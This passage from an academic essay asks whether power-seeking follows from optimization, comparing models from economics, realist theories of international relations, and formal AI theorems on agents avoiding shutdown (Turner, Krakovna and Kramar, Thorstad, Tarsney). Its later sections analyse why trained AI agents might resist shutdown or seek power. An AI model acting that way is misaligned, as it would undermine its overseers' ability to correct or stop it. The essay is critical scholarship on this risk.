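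The statistician Cosma Shalizi argues in *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018) that institutions produce the results in Becker's models by holding shoppers to their budgets and forcing firms that keep losing money to close. A state-owned factory would not have to close if the government always covered its losses. Shalizi also thinks it odd to defend an assumption by showing that it makes no difference to the result.

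Becker took prices as given. His critic Israel Kirzner objected that consumers who choose at random can't explain how prices reach the right level. Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer (2013), in *The economic consequences of homo economicus*, think later simulations answer this objection. The best known is by Gode and Sunder (1993), who replaced the traders in an experimental auction with programs that made random bids and offers. The programs couldn't pay more for an item than it was worth to them or sell it for less than it cost them. If a buyer values something at £70 and a seller can supply it for £30, their trade creates a gain of £40, whatever price they agree. The random traders achieved close to 100% of the possible gains.

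Steven Gjerstad and Jason Shachat dispute the stronger reading of this result. In *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, they show that prices in the simulations did not converge and argue that the limit on buyers is unnatural. Paola Tubaro's *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation* adds that the traders are more rational than people had believed, because each trade they make leaves them better off. The programs therefore have a crude goal, since they refuse any trade that would lose them money.

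Even if we accept Gode and Sunder's result, it is about efficiency, and market power works by preventing efficient trades. The monopolist in our example turns away a customer who would pay £59 for something that costs £20 to make. Random traders have no reason to do that. They would also be just as likely to buy a rival when the purchase lost money as when it was profitable, as long as they could afford it.

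Very large firms can appear by chance alone, even if none is better run than the rest or seeks to grow. Suppose 1,024 firms start at the same size, and in each decade every firm either doubles or halves, with equal probability. After ten decades, on average one firm will have doubled every time, and ten more will have doubled in every decade but one. These eleven firms, about 1% of the total, will account for roughly 38% of all business.

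The French engineer Robert Gibrat proposed a model of this kind in 1931, in which a firm's expected rate of growth doesn't depend on its size. Simon and Charles Bonini later worked on such models. With some additions, such as a minimum size, they can produce the pattern that Robert Axtell (2001) found in American data, where firms with more than 1,000 employees are about a tenth as common as firms with more than 100. Real growth isn't purely random, and large firms' growth rates vary less than small firms'. But we can't infer from the existence of giant companies that their managers were seeking size.

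| Result | Does it survive without maximization? | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| A monopoly sells less than competing firms | Yes, on average | A limit on losses, and no entry by rivals |
| Surviving firms use less labour after wages rise | Yes | Lasting differences between firms |
| A few firms become very large | Yes | Random growth that builds on earlier growth |
| A monopolist earns the highest possible profit | No | A profit objective and accurate knowledge |
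| Firms try to gain market power | Not if they choose at random, but sometimes if they satisfice | A goal that market power serves |

### Organizations with other goals

The companies in most of this research have much the same official objective, as do the organisms in optimality models. Non-profit hospitals offer a better comparison because they have no shareholders and usually say they exist to serve patients. Emmett Keeler, Glenn Melnick and Jack Zwanziger (1999) found that by the 1990s, non-profit hospitals in California charged more where they had less competition, as for-profit hospitals did. Cory Capps, Dennis Carlton and Guy David (2020) found no evidence that non-profit hospitals responded to greater market power by providing more charity care than for-profit ones.

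This is some of the best support for instrumental convergence from economics, since extra income helps a hospital do almost anything its managers might want. But managers at both kinds of hospital may want much the same things, such as higher salaries and newer buildings, in which case the hospitals don't really have different final goals. A hospital can also charge high prices because it is the only one in town, even if it never tried to become the only one.

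## Do realist theories derive the pursuit of power or assume it?

Some realist theories assume the pursuit of power, and others try to derive it. Hans Morgenthau defined a state's interest in terms of power, while Kenneth Waltz and John Mearsheimer tried to derive the pursuit of power from states' desire to survive. Waltz concluded that sensible states want enough power to be safe, and Mearsheimer concluded that they want as much as they can get. Realists usually measure power by a state's armed forces and by the population and wealth that could support larger forces. One common index averages a state's shares of the world's population, city-dwellers, iron and steel production, energy use, soldiers and military spending.

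### Morgenthau's two reasons for wanting power

In *Politics Among Nations* (1948), Morgenthau told scholars to put themselves in a statesman's position and ask what a rational person would do. But he had already assumed the statesman's goal, because he defined interest in terms of power. He also sorted political policies into those that keep power, those that increase it and those that display it, which leaves no place for a government that wants none of these. Morgenthau accepted that countries do many other things, such as exchanging scientific information, but he didn't count them as politics.

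Morgenthau had two explanations of why people struggle for power. According to Waltz's *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (1988), Morgenthau saw that a struggle could begin simply because people want scarce things. This is instrumental convergence on a small scale, as when two farmers who want water for different crops both have a reason to want control of the river. But Morgenthau kept returning to a second explanation, that people desire power for its own sake. If he was right about that, power is a final goal, and power-hungry rulers are no evidence for instrumental convergence.

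### What Waltz says about rationality

Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979) comes much closer to Bostrom's argument. He assumes that states live under anarchy, meaning that no higher authority governs them, and that they seek at least to survive. Their other aims may be anything from conquering the world to being left alone. He points out that a state must survive to achieve any aim except its own disappearance. Power is one means of survival, and he warns that states must not let it become their aim.

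Waltz's remarks on rationality are harder to reconcile. He writes that states try "in more or less sensible ways" to achieve their ends, but also that his theory "requires no assumptions of rationality". Mearsheimer (2009), in *Reckless States and Realism*, takes the second remark at face value and reads Waltz as relying on selection and imitation instead. For example, after Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71, other powers copied its military staff system.

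Mearsheimer then asks how Waltz's states would behave if they did calculate well. They would try to be a little stronger than their likely rivals, but would seldom start wars and never try to dominate their region, because other states would combine to stop them. He calls this a "rather benign realist world". In Waltz's theory, much of the danger comes from states that ignore these incentives, often because an interest group or a badly advised leader has too much influence at home.

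In Waltz's theory, states that were better optimizers would fight less and seize less power. This is strong evidence that realists don't derive unlimited power-seeking just from treating states as optimizers.

Waltz's theory is hard to test against the behaviour of particular states. Mearsheimer notes that a reckless great power doesn't contradict it, because Waltz claims to explain outcomes rather than what individual states do. Historians can check his main claim about outcomes, that balances of power keep forming.

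### Mearsheimer's five assumptions

In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), Mearsheimer starts from the five assumptions that Hendrycks later adapted for machines: anarchy, the capacity to do harm, uncertainty about intentions, the priority of survival, and rationality. He concludes that a state is safest when it is the only great power in its region and no other region has an equivalent power. He thinks oceans make it practically impossible for any state to dominate the world.

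Slenzok points out that it may be safe to be a hegemon, or dominant state, but very dangerous to try to become one. Four of the five modern attempts that Mearsheimer discusses ended in defeat: Napoleon's, Germany's under Wilhelm II and under Hitler, and Japan's in the 1930s and 1940s. Only the United States succeeded, and its neighbours were exceptionally weak.

Suppose a state cares about nothing except its chance of still being independent in fifty years. If it bids for hegemony and succeeds, it is certain to survive, and if it fails, it has a 50% chance. When the bid succeeds with probability p, the state's overall chance of survival is

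p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p.

If one bid in five succeeds, a state that makes a bid has a 60% chance of surviving. A state with a 90% chance of surviving without a bid should therefore leave its neighbours alone, unless its bid has more than an 80% chance of success. But if its chance of surviving without a bid is only 55%, it should make the attempt. States with the same objective and rule of choice should therefore adopt opposite policies depending on how dangerous the world is and how often such bids succeed.

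### Where offensive and defensive realists part

Defensive realists accept anarchy, uncertainty and the importance of survival, and they think that security usually calls for restraint. Many of them think that a rational state would act with restraint, and they look inside the state to explain why real states often don't. Barry Posen blames military organizations, which he thinks follow their own preferences when there is no serious threat. Jack Snyder blames interest groups that can persuade the rest of the government to adopt bad ideas, and Stephen Van Evera blames armies with too much influence over policy.

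Defensive realists disagree with Mearsheimer mainly about whether expansion benefits a state. They expect threatened states to join forces quickly, and many think modern conditions usually favour the defender. Mearsheimer replies that threatened states often leave the fighting to someone else. He also cites a count of 63 wars between 1815 and 1980, of which the initiator won 39, or about 60%. This suggests that aggression can benefit the aggressor, but most of those wars were much smaller than a war to conquer a continent.

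| | Morgenthau | Waltz | Mearsheimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What states want | Power, partly for its own sake | At least survival | Survival above all |
| Why they want power | It defines their interest | It helps them survive, up to a point | The strongest state is the safest |
| Are they rational? | The theorist treats statesmen as if they were | Not necessarily | Yes |
| How far sensible states go | As far as prudence allows | Far enough to keep their position | To regional hegemony, when the chance is good enough |

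Glenn Snyder, in *Mearsheimer's World*, praised Mearsheimer's book as a major theoretical advance. But he also argued, in a passage Slenzok quotes, that aggression doesn't follow from the five assumptions without an unstated one, that great powers value security very highly. Slenzok goes further, saying that Mearsheimer needs them to value it absolutely. Real governments also want schools and pensions, and each additional tank adds less to their security than the one before. A country about as secure as Turkey might reasonably decide it was safe enough.

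This criticism works well against endless military spending. If another army division raises a state's chance of survival from 98% to 98.1%, only a government that puts security before everything else will buy it regardless of the cost. But putting security first doesn't explain bids for hegemony. The state in the calculation cares only about survival, and it still shouldn't bid for hegemony when its chance of survival is already 90%.

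A better candidate for the missing premise is Mearsheimer's claim that states must assume the worst about their rivals' intentions. The political scientist Shiping Tang calls this a sixth assumption. In the calculation, a state that thinks it has only a 50% chance of surviving if it does nothing should make a bid whenever p is above zero. But uncertainty about a neighbour's intentions doesn't justify assuming the worst. Slenzok's example is Canada, which can't be certain that the United States won't invade but has good grounds to think it won't. And a state that assumes the worst about its rivals should also expect them to unite against it, which makes a bid less likely to succeed.

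In *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy* (2026), Mearsheimer still describes great-power competition as endemic to the modern system of industrialized nation-states. But states also compete in Waltz's theory, so competition alone doesn't show which of them is right.

### Does a rational state put survival first?

Fearon, another political scientist, objects that a company's owners may profit from a merger that ends the company, so anarchy alone can't explain why states insist on remaining separate. States sometimes give up their separate existence, as East Germany did when it joined West Germany in 1990, after its voters had backed parties that wanted unification.

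In *How States Think* (2023), Mearsheimer and Sebastian Rosato answer that companies exist to make money for their owners, but "political entities exist in order to exist". People depend on their communities and create states to protect them. Slenzok replies that this confuses the survival of a person with that of a nation, since nations often ask people to die for them. Leaders may also care more about staying in office than about their country's position in thirty years, and the most serious threats to their jobs are usually domestic.

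The answer that states exist in order to exist creates a different difficulty for instrumental convergence, because it implies that they want survival for its own sake. Power might still be an instrumental goal, but survival would not be. Mearsheimer, by contrast, argued in 2001 that survival matters partly because a dead state can't pursue any other goal, which makes survival an instrumental goal.

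Most of *How States Think* defends the claim that states are usually rational. Mearsheimer and Rosato count a decision as rational if policymakers base it on a credible theory of how the world works and reach it after serious deliberation, so a rational decision can still turn out disastrously. They classify Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor and Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union as rational, but not the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

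In *How States Think*, Mearsheimer and Rosato reject defining rationality as maximizing expected utility, because leaders rarely know the probabilities. Even if they are right about every case, they have not shown that states optimize. Their definition also doesn't require a state to seek power. They accept some liberal theories as credible, including the theory that democracies don't fight one another, and they regard the American decision to expand NATO as rational even though its supporters relied on such theories. A government that followed defensive realism after careful discussion would be just as rational as one that followed Mearsheimer's offensive realism. To derive the pursuit of hegemony from this kind of rationality, Mearsheimer would still have to show that the evidence favours his theory.

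### What the historical record shows

Waltz expects balances of power to form repeatedly. William Wohlforth and several colleagues tested this in *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (2007), using eight case studies from outside modern Europe that cover more than 2,000 years. They found no general tendency towards balance. Assyria, Rome and the Chinese state of Qin all overcame their rivals, and Qin had conquered its last rival by 221 BC. Threatened states often failed to cooperate because each hoped others would do the fighting. Conquerors did better when they could govern what they had taken.

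These findings count against Waltz and weaken the defensive realists' case for restraint. The four failed bids that Slenzok lists all took place within about 150 years, and a ruler of Qin would have had good reason to expect better odds. But we can't infer from the success of a conquest whether the conqueror wanted security, glory or land.

From 1368 to 1841, China was by far the strongest state in East Asia but left most of its neighbours independent. David Kang, who also worked on the 2007 study, counted only two wars among China, Korea, Vietnam and Japan in that period. China invaded Vietnam in one of them, but for most of the period it accepted tribute and ceremonial deference from smaller states. Critics point out that China fought the peoples on its northern and western frontiers much more often. Both observations are consistent with a strong state expanding where its leaders see a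 threat or an opportunity, but not with one that always takes whatever it can.

Tanisha Fazal's *State Death* (2007) counts 207 states that existed at some time between 1816 and 2000, of which 66 died, 50 of them violently. The deaths include some states that later returned, such as the Netherlands, which Germany occupied in 1940. Still, the count shows that fear of conquest was once reasonable. Violent state death has become rare since 1945, and Fazal attributes much of this change to a norm against conquest. When Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990, a coalition led by the United States drove it out within seven months.

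Fazal also found that states were especially likely to die if they lay between two rivals. Each rival might have preferred to leave such a state alone, but feared that the other would take it first. The rivals' behavior fits offensive realism rather well, but the pattern of deaths fits less well with the idea that selection rewards wise policy, because a state can't move to a safer place. A state that survives may owe this to its location, like Enke's houseflies that happened to be indoors.

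In *Graceful Decline?* (2011), Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent studied 18 cases since 1870 in which a great power began to fall behind. They found that the declining state reduced its commitments in at least 11 of them and perhaps as many as 15. Britain, for example, settled its disputes with the United States around 1900, allied with Japan, and concentrated more of its navy near home to face Germany. Some of the states that cut back later regained their former rank, but none of those that refused to did.

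Retrenchment is hard to reconcile with the idea that states always cling to every possession. It fits much better with a state that wants long-run power and gives up a distant base for the same reason that a bird leaves a half-eaten patch of food. To decide between defensive realism and Mearsheimer's theory, we would need to know what such states do once they have recovered. Stopping at a comfortable level of safety would support defensive realism, while expanding again would support Mearsheimer.

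### The competition to be a great power

Rendall thinks both kinds of realist are wrong to assume that great powers seek security. Selection can't explain why great powers would seek it, because survival is so easy that Norway, Niger and North Korea all manage it. Becoming and remaining a great power is much harder, and he argues that the states that succeed behave as if they were trying to maximize their influence.

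He compares Sweden with Prussia. Sweden gave up competing with the great powers in the eighteenth century and has had a fairly quiet history since. Prussia kept expanding and became Germany, which fought two world wars and was then divided. Sweden made the better choice for security, but Prussia did far more to shape European politics.

A calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose 1,000 states each gamble on five wars. A state has a 60% chance of winning each war, which is Mearsheimer's figure for attackers. A win doubles its territory, and a loss destroys the state. After five wars, only about 78 states will remain, each 32 times its original size. Together they will hold about two and a half times the territory that the 1,000 states started with. Anyone who studied only the largest states would find that all of them had gambled, even though gambling had destroyed 92% of the states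 that tried it.

In this account, states can expand without anyone calculating anything or wanting influence. Rendall borrows an example from the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who imagined a seventh-century Arab explaining that he fought because it was God's will. Other expansionist states have believed in a national mission or a duty to spread their form of government. If such beliefs make states expand, and expansion makes some of them great powers, then many great powers will hold such beliefs.

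Survival and power usually appear together on lists of instrumental goals, but here they conflict, because a state that put survival first would refuse the gambles by which others become great powers. Rendall's argument therefore supports a claim only about states that become great powers. It also doesn't establish that those states wanted power as a means to something else, since valuing conquest for its own sake could lead them to take the same gambles.

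He adds that selection also works inside states. Voters mostly want safety, so in democracies cautious politicians tend to win office, even when a more aggressive policy would give the country more influence. He thinks this helps explain why much of Europe has been peaceful since 1945. He suggests that democracies have survived alongside more aggressive rivals partly because they are more productive, much as some worker-owned firms survive without maximizing profit.

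Rendall argues from well-chosen cases and doesn't test his thesis on a large sample of states. A proper test would have to measure how expansionist a state's beliefs were before it expanded. Otherwise we could attribute expansionist beliefs to every state that became great and overlook them in those that failed.

### States that follow rules

Political scientists have also simulated states that follow simple rules. In 1977, Stuart Bremer and Michael Mihalka did this on a map of hexagonal states. A state compared its strength with a neighbour's, with some error, and attacked if it expected to win. Both sides could look for allies, and the winners took territory. In most runs, few states stayed independent for long, and a single state often came to dominate.

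Thomas Cusack and Richard Stoll developed this approach in *Exploring Realpolitik* (1990). They had some states attack whenever they expected to win, and others join the weaker side against any state that threatened to become dominant. They also varied how much damage wars did and how the winners divided the spoils. One state often conquered the rest here too, but how long several states survived depended on which rules the states followed.

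In *Emergent Actors in World Politics* (1997), Lars-Erik Cederman divided simulated states into predators, which attacked when they had a large enough local advantage, and others that fought only when attacked. In some runs several large powers emerged and held one another in check, while in others a single predator took over. Cederman found that strong defences and defensive alliances could make a takeover more likely, although many realists would expect them to prevent one. This can happen if strong defences stop most predators from growing, because the first one to break through then meets no rival of its own size.

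None of these artificial states searches for its best option, so one power can come to dominate a world without any state optimizing. But the programmers made at least some of the states prone to attacking weaker neighbours. The simulations therefore show what happens when such states exist, but they don't explain why states would become that way.

Even the habit may matter less than the rules of conquest. Suppose there are 100 states, every war ends with one state absorbing another, and states never break up. After 99 wars only one state will be left, even if each war starts by accident and a coin toss decides the winner. But real states do break up. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 today, largely because empires collapsed.

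Now suppose that only half of the 100 states ever attack. If a state that successfully defends itself gains no territory, only attackers can grow, so any state that eventually rules the whole map must be an attacker. But if defenders absorb the attackers they defeat, and attackers usually lose, most of the attackers will disappear and the wars will stop with many cautious states still in place. Whether selection favours aggression therefore depends on how often attacks succeed and what happens to the states whose attacks fail. Mearsheimer and the defensive realists disagree mostly about these two questions.

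## Do the power-seeking theorems for AI need optimal agents?

The power-seeking theorems for AI don't all need optimal agents, but they do need agents that can pick an outcome and bring it about. Most also assume, roughly, that an agent is as likely to value one state of the world as another. Theorists usually measure an agent's power by how well it could do, on average, across many possible goals.

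### What the original theorem shows

Imagine a robot in a corridor with two doors. One leads to a switch that shuts the robot down permanently. The other leads to a hall, from which the robot can go to a garden, a kitchen or a library. It then stays in whichever one it chooses.

Turner and colleagues would model this as a Markov decision process, in which the robot collects a reward at every step for the state it is in, and shutdown is one of the states. The model multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.5, a reward three steps away counts for an eighth of its value, and with γ = 0.99, for about 97%.

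They define the power of a state s as

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V*(s) − R(s)].

Here R(s) is the reward for s itself, and V*(s) is the largest discounted total the robot could collect from s onwards. The average is over many reward functions, each representing a different goal. The formula subtracts R(s) because the robot is already in s and can't change what it gets there. The fraction at the front converts the total into a reward per step. If every state's reward is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2 and the hall, which leads to three places, has a power of 3/4.

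These figures depend on which goals go into the average. If we included only goals that reward shutdown, no state would have more power than the shutdown state.

Turner and colleagues deal with this by counting. Suppose the four final states have rewards of 4, 3, 2 and 1. There are 24 ways to assign these rewards, and the 4 goes to shutdown in six of them and to the garden, kitchen or library in the other 18. A far-sighted robot gives far more weight to the reward in its final state than to any reward in the corridor or the hall, so it takes the hall door in 18 of the 24 cases.

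The theorem defines "most reward functions" by taking any reward function, listing every way of rearranging its rewards among the states, and counting how many arrangements favour each set of options. It guarantees only that at least as many arrangements favour the larger set as the smaller one. Under an extra condition, strictly more arrangements favour the larger set for at least some reward functions.

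The proof works by swapping rewards. If an arrangement makes shutdown the best state, swapping the shutdown reward with the garden's makes the garden the best state instead. Different arrangements remain different after the swap, so at least as many favour the hall door as favour shutdown. The argument also works in much bigger environments, as long as one set of options contains a relabelled copy of the other. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who walks into a ghost is stuck with "game over", but one who stays alive can still reach thousands of other outcomes. For most reward functions, an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward would therefore avoid dying immediately.

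A maximizer sometimes passes up power, so the theorem isn't true by definition. Suppose a traveller can drive to a large junction that leads to three towns, or to a small one that leads to only two of them. The large junction has a power of 3/4 and the small one 2/3. But two-thirds of the time her favourite town is one of those two, and she gets there sooner through the small junction. Turner and colleagues give an example with these numbers, in which going to the more powerful position is best only a third of the time.

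"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" makes only limited claims about real machines. Its theorems assume an agent that sees everything in an environment with a finite number of states and always acts optimally, which trained agents rarely do in complicated environments. The paper also notes that we don't yet formally understand when agents that seek power would disempower others.

### The same odds without a maximizer

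Now suppose we draw each final state's reward independently from the same continuous distribution. Each of the four states is equally likely to be the best, so a far-sighted maximizer takes the hall door three times in four. So does a robot that heads for the worst state, because each is equally likely to be the worst. A robot that ignores the rewards, picks one of the four states at random and goes there also takes the hall door three times in four.

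A robot that tosses a coin between the two doors takes the hall door only half the time. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, compare acting at random to turning a steering wheel at random, and pursuing a randomly chosen goal to driving to a randomly chosen destination. The driver needs to know the way even if she has no good reason for going there.

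| How the robot decides | Chance of taking the hall door |
|---|---|
| Heads for the best final state | 75% |
| Heads for the worst final state | 75% |
| Heads for a final state picked at random | 75% |
| Tosses a coin between the doors | 50% |
| Maximizes only its next reward | 50% |
| Heads for the best, but the garden, kitchen and library always share one reward | 50% |
| Heads for the best, but shutdown always pays 0.9 and the others pay a random amount between 0 and 1 | 27% |

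The robot that looks only one step ahead compares shutdown with the hall, so the places beyond the hall don't affect its choice. When the garden, kitchen and library share a reward, a far-sighted maximizer has only two different rewards to compare. When shutdown has a reward of 0.9, the robot chooses it only if the other three places all have lower rewards, which happens with probability 0.9³, or about 73%.

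The 75% comes from symmetry. If a robot's way of deciding treats the final states alike apart from their rewards, and any reward is as likely to fall on one state as on another, then the robot must end up in each state a quarter of the time. Three of the four states are beyond the hall, so it ends up there 75% of the time. This reasoning doesn't require the robot to choose well. It fails for the robots in the last two rows, even though they are perfect maximizers, because their goals lack this symmetry.

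The models in the other three fields don't use this reasoning. They usually start from one fixed objective, such as fitness or profit, and don't average over everything the actor might want.

The robot that picks its destination at random gains nothing from having more places to choose from, so it has no reason to value power as such. Going through the hall door is still an instrumental goal whenever it has picked the garden, because it can't get there any other way.

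### Retargetable agents

Turner and Tadepalli turn this observation into a general theorem. They consider any procedure that chooses between two sets of outcomes, A and B, and has settings that affect its choice. The settings, written θ, might be rewards or anything else. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if there is a rearrangement φ of the settings that reverses every choice in favour of A:

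if p(A | θ) > p(B | θ), then p(B | φ·θ) > p(A | φ·θ).

Here p(A | θ) is the probability that the procedure leads to an outcome in A under the settings θ. If there are n such rearrangements and they never produce the same settings twice, then for every arrangement that makes A more likely than B, at least n make B more likely than A. B is therefore at least as likely as A in at least n/(n + 1) of the arrangements. For the robot, we can swap the shutdown reward with the garden's, the kitchen's or the library's, so n = 3 and the fraction is 3/4.

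The theorem covers agents that:

- maximize expected utility;
- minimize expected utility;
- choose better outcomes more often, in proportion to the exponential of their expected utility (economists and AI researchers call this Boltzmann rationality);
- draw a few outcomes at random and take the best of them;
- choose at random among all outcomes that are good enough;
- choose at random from, say, the best tenth of outcomes, which AI researchers call quantilizing.

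More generally, it covers choices that depend only on the expected utilities of the available outcomes. For example, suppose Pac-Man values death at 10, an apple at 5 and a cherry at 0. Under one version of the Boltzmann rule, he chooses death about 99.3% of the time. If we swap the values of death and the apple, he survives about 99.3% of the time.

The version of satisficing in this list leaves out agents that consider their options in order and take the first that is good enough, as the fisherman did. Suppose each final state has a 50% chance of being good enough. If our robot considers shutdown first, it will shut itself down at least half the time. If it considers the places beyond the hall first, it will take the hall door at least seven times in eight. The symmetry no longer holds, because the robot's choice depends on the order of search as well as the rewards.

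The settings don't have to be goals. In another of Turner and Tadepalli's examples, a number from 1 to 6 determines what Pac-Man does, and he dies only if the number is 1. This procedure is retargetable because changing the 1 to any other number saves him. He survives under five of the six settings, but we can't work out how often he will die without knowing how someone picks the number, because if the factory always sets it to 1, he will die every time.

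### How much skill does an agent need?

Turner and Tadepalli illustrate their theorem with *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. The player starts with five possible actions: go up, down, left or right, or jump. Suppose that every action except going down leads to death. If we can retarget an agent only from one action to another, the theorem predicts that it will die under most settings, because four of the five actions are deadly. If we can retarget it from one final outcome to another, the theorem predicts that it will usually go down and survive, because nearly all the outcomes it might aim for require it to be alive.

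An agent also has to be able to reach the outcomes. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to get out of the first room of the game. No choice of rewards will make it leave, so it isn't retargetable in this sense. If an algorithm can explore a few rooms further, the agent it trains may stay in the first room to take a key that is worth more than a sword elsewhere. If we swap the two items' values, the agent will go and get the sword.

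This complicates the measurement of power too. Turner and colleagues point out that some sequence of actions would lead any of their readers to choose a winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say readers have the power to win. They suggest replacing the optimal plan in their definition with the best plan the agent knows. In one of their examples, an agent could in principle reach five final states but has almost no chance of finding two of them. With random rewards between 0 and 1, an optimal agent would have a power of 5/6, and this agent would have a power of 3/4.

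Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will be more retargetable, partly because a useful method must be able to train agents for many different tasks. This is plausible for tasks, but a method that is retargetable across tasks may not be retargetable with respect to shutdown. Customers could want a robot that does a hundred jobs and accepts shutdown during all of them. The theorem applies only to rearrangements that produce settings the agent could have, and Turner and Tadepalli say that it doesn't apply to agents that aren't retargetable.

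### Goals that survive training

A trained agent doesn't get its goals from a random rearrangement of rewards. Rewards change how an agent behaves during training, but the agent may not pursue those rewards afterwards, as Alexander Turner argued in a 2022 essay, *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*.

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) therefore considers only goals that fit what the agent did in training. Its example is CoinRun, a game in which an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the end of the level, so "get the coin" and "reach the end" fitted the agent's behaviour equally well. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

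Suppose a trained agent meets a new situation in which it can shut itself down or carry on. The states it could reach from there played no part in its training, so we can rearrange their rewards without changing how well its goal fits its past behaviour. Krakovna and Kramar use the retargetability theorem to show that at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit this behaviour lead the agent to avoid shutdown, where n is the number of states it can revisit often enough that they count for more than a single visit after discounting. The minimum is 75% with three such states and 99% with 99.

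In their model, unlike in the original theorem, the agent receives the shutdown reward only once but can collect rewards from other states repeatedly. Suppose the robot can go straight to the garden, kitchen or library and stay there, and γ = 0.9. A reward of 1 at every step is then worth as much as a single reward of 10, so the robot chooses shutdown only if its reward is at least ten times the largest of the other three. With random rewards between 0 and 1, that happens in about one in 4,000 cases.

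But if we subtract 1 from every reward, so they all lie between −1 and 0, the robot chooses shutdown about 86% of the time. It now receives a negative reward at every step in any of the other places, but only once if it shuts down. Krakovna and Kramar rule this out by assuming that no reward is negative. In the original model, where the robot keeps receiving the shutdown reward forever, subtracting the same amount from every reward would not change its choice.

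They list several other assumptions that they would like future work to relax: the agent learns a goal, the goal is picked at random from those that fit its training, and the agent can't get from the new situation back to any state it saw in training. The last assumption is strong. Suppose developers train a robot to accept its off switch in an office and then move it to a factory. To apply the theorem, we would have to treat the factory's off switch as entirely new, with a value unrelated to anything the robot had learned in the office.

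They also bring back the assumption of optimality. They count a goal as fitting the agent's training only if the agent's behaviour in training was optimal for that goal, and they assume that the agent will pursue the goal optimally in the new situation. Their account of where goals come from is more realistic, but these assumptions give up some of the generality that Turner and Tadepalli gained.

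### What are we counting?

Thorstad objects to the counting itself. He imagines developers replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move between but never leave. In each state, it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If the action that once led to shutdown now leads to 97 of the 100 possible final states, and each final state's reward is an independent random draw, a far-sighted maximizer will take that action 97 times in 100.

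Defenders of the theorem could accept this, but then the danger is easy to remove, because developers only have to build a Dreamland. Or they could reply that any sophisticated agent would see that the 97 states are much the same and value them similarly. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but he points out that if an agent's behaviour doesn't depend on how many states there are in Dreamland, we can't infer much from shutdown being only one state.

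The reply is surely right about counting sheep. If all 97 states share one reward, there are again only four different options to compare, and the robot takes the hall door 75% of the time. A defender would then have to explain why the garden, kitchen and library should each get a separately drawn reward. She could say that useful machines will have goals about the outside world, and that the differences between a garden and a kitchen matter for goals such as growing tomatoes. This is reasonable, but it is a claim about what goals machines will have, and counting states can't establish it.

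Thorstad's other main objection is about rearranging goals. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1, and robbing, blackmailing and murdering her at −100, −150 and −500. Of the 24 ways to rearrange these values, 18 would make one of the crimes his favourite option. It doesn't follow that he was lucky to turn out law-abiding, or that he would be more likely to become a criminal if there were more crimes to choose from. He thinks a superintelligent machine that prefers shutdown to harming people might not be lucky either.

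Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this. They note that some arrangements may be more likely than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify good rewards, though rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking may be hard to find. Krakovna and Kramar go further by excluding goals that don't fit the agent's training, but they weight the remaining goals equally. Thorstad is right that a count of possible goals doesn't tell us how likely each one is. But his example is reassuring because human biology and upbringing tend to produce people who don't rob old ladies, and we can't assume that training does the same for machines.

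He also doubts that avoiding shutdown is the right thing to prove. Resistance to shutdown helps explain why we couldn't easily stop a machine that wants to take over the world, but not why it would want to take over in the first place. Our robot, for example, avoids shutdown simply by going through the other door.

### Can we avoid the counting?

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow also starts from random desires in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), but he uses decision theory to work out what an agent with those desires would do. He finds that such an agent would tend to leave less to chance, keep its desires unchanged, and make choices that give it more options later. He does not find a similar tendency for the other means on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources.

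Gallow also doubts that a tendency to keep options open would threaten people. Thorstad reports Gallow's argument that disempowering humans could close off options, for example by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with. Like Hendrycks, Gallow finds the claim that power is useful uninteresting if it follows from the definition of power.

Tarsney objects that the earlier theorems assume a particular kind of goal, a discounted sum of rewards over time, and particular kinds of environment. In his own model an agent can rank final outcomes in any way at all. A plan gives the agent a lottery, meaning a probability for each outcome, and it has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries. He makes "wider" precise in three ways:

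- **Inclusion:** the more powerful position offers every lottery that the other one does, and at least one more.
- **Interiority:** it also lets the agent adjust any of the other position's lotteries slightly in every direction.
- **Permuted inclusion:** it offers every lottery that the other one does, and at least one more, once we relabel the outcomes.

He then gives an agent random goals, without favouring any outcome in advance. If two positions differ by inclusion, the agent is more likely than not to choose the more powerful one. If they differ by interiority, it is almost certain to do so. If they differ by permuted inclusion, the only guarantee is that it is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the other.

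To see why permuted inclusion is so weak, suppose a café has two counters. The left one gives a customer coffee with probability 1/2, tea with probability 1/3 and water with probability 1/6. The right one lets her choose between two lotteries, both of which also give water with probability 1/6. The first gives coffee with probability 1/3 and tea with probability 1/2, and the second gives coffee with probability 1/6 and tea with probability 2/3. The right counter is more powerful, because its first lottery is the left counter's with tea and coffee swapped, and it also offers the second. But anyone who prefers coffee to tea will go left, and anyone who prefers tea will go right. The second lottery attracts only people who would have gone right anyway, so if customers' tastes are random, half of them will go to each counter.

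The robot's two doors also differ only by permuted inclusion, because it can't shut itself down once it is in the hall. If we put an off switch in the hall, the doors would differ by inclusion. A far-sighted maximizer would then lose nothing by taking the hall door, whatever its goals were, and we could show this without counting goals.

But this argument requires an agent that will choose well later. A recovering gambler, for example, might be wise to stay out of a casino even though he could walk in and bet nothing. Tarsney assumes that his agent maximizes expected utility and is certain that it always will. Turner and Tadepalli's argument doesn't need a maximizer, but it does need counting, which Tarsney's argument from inclusion hardly uses.

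### Will AI maximize expected utility?

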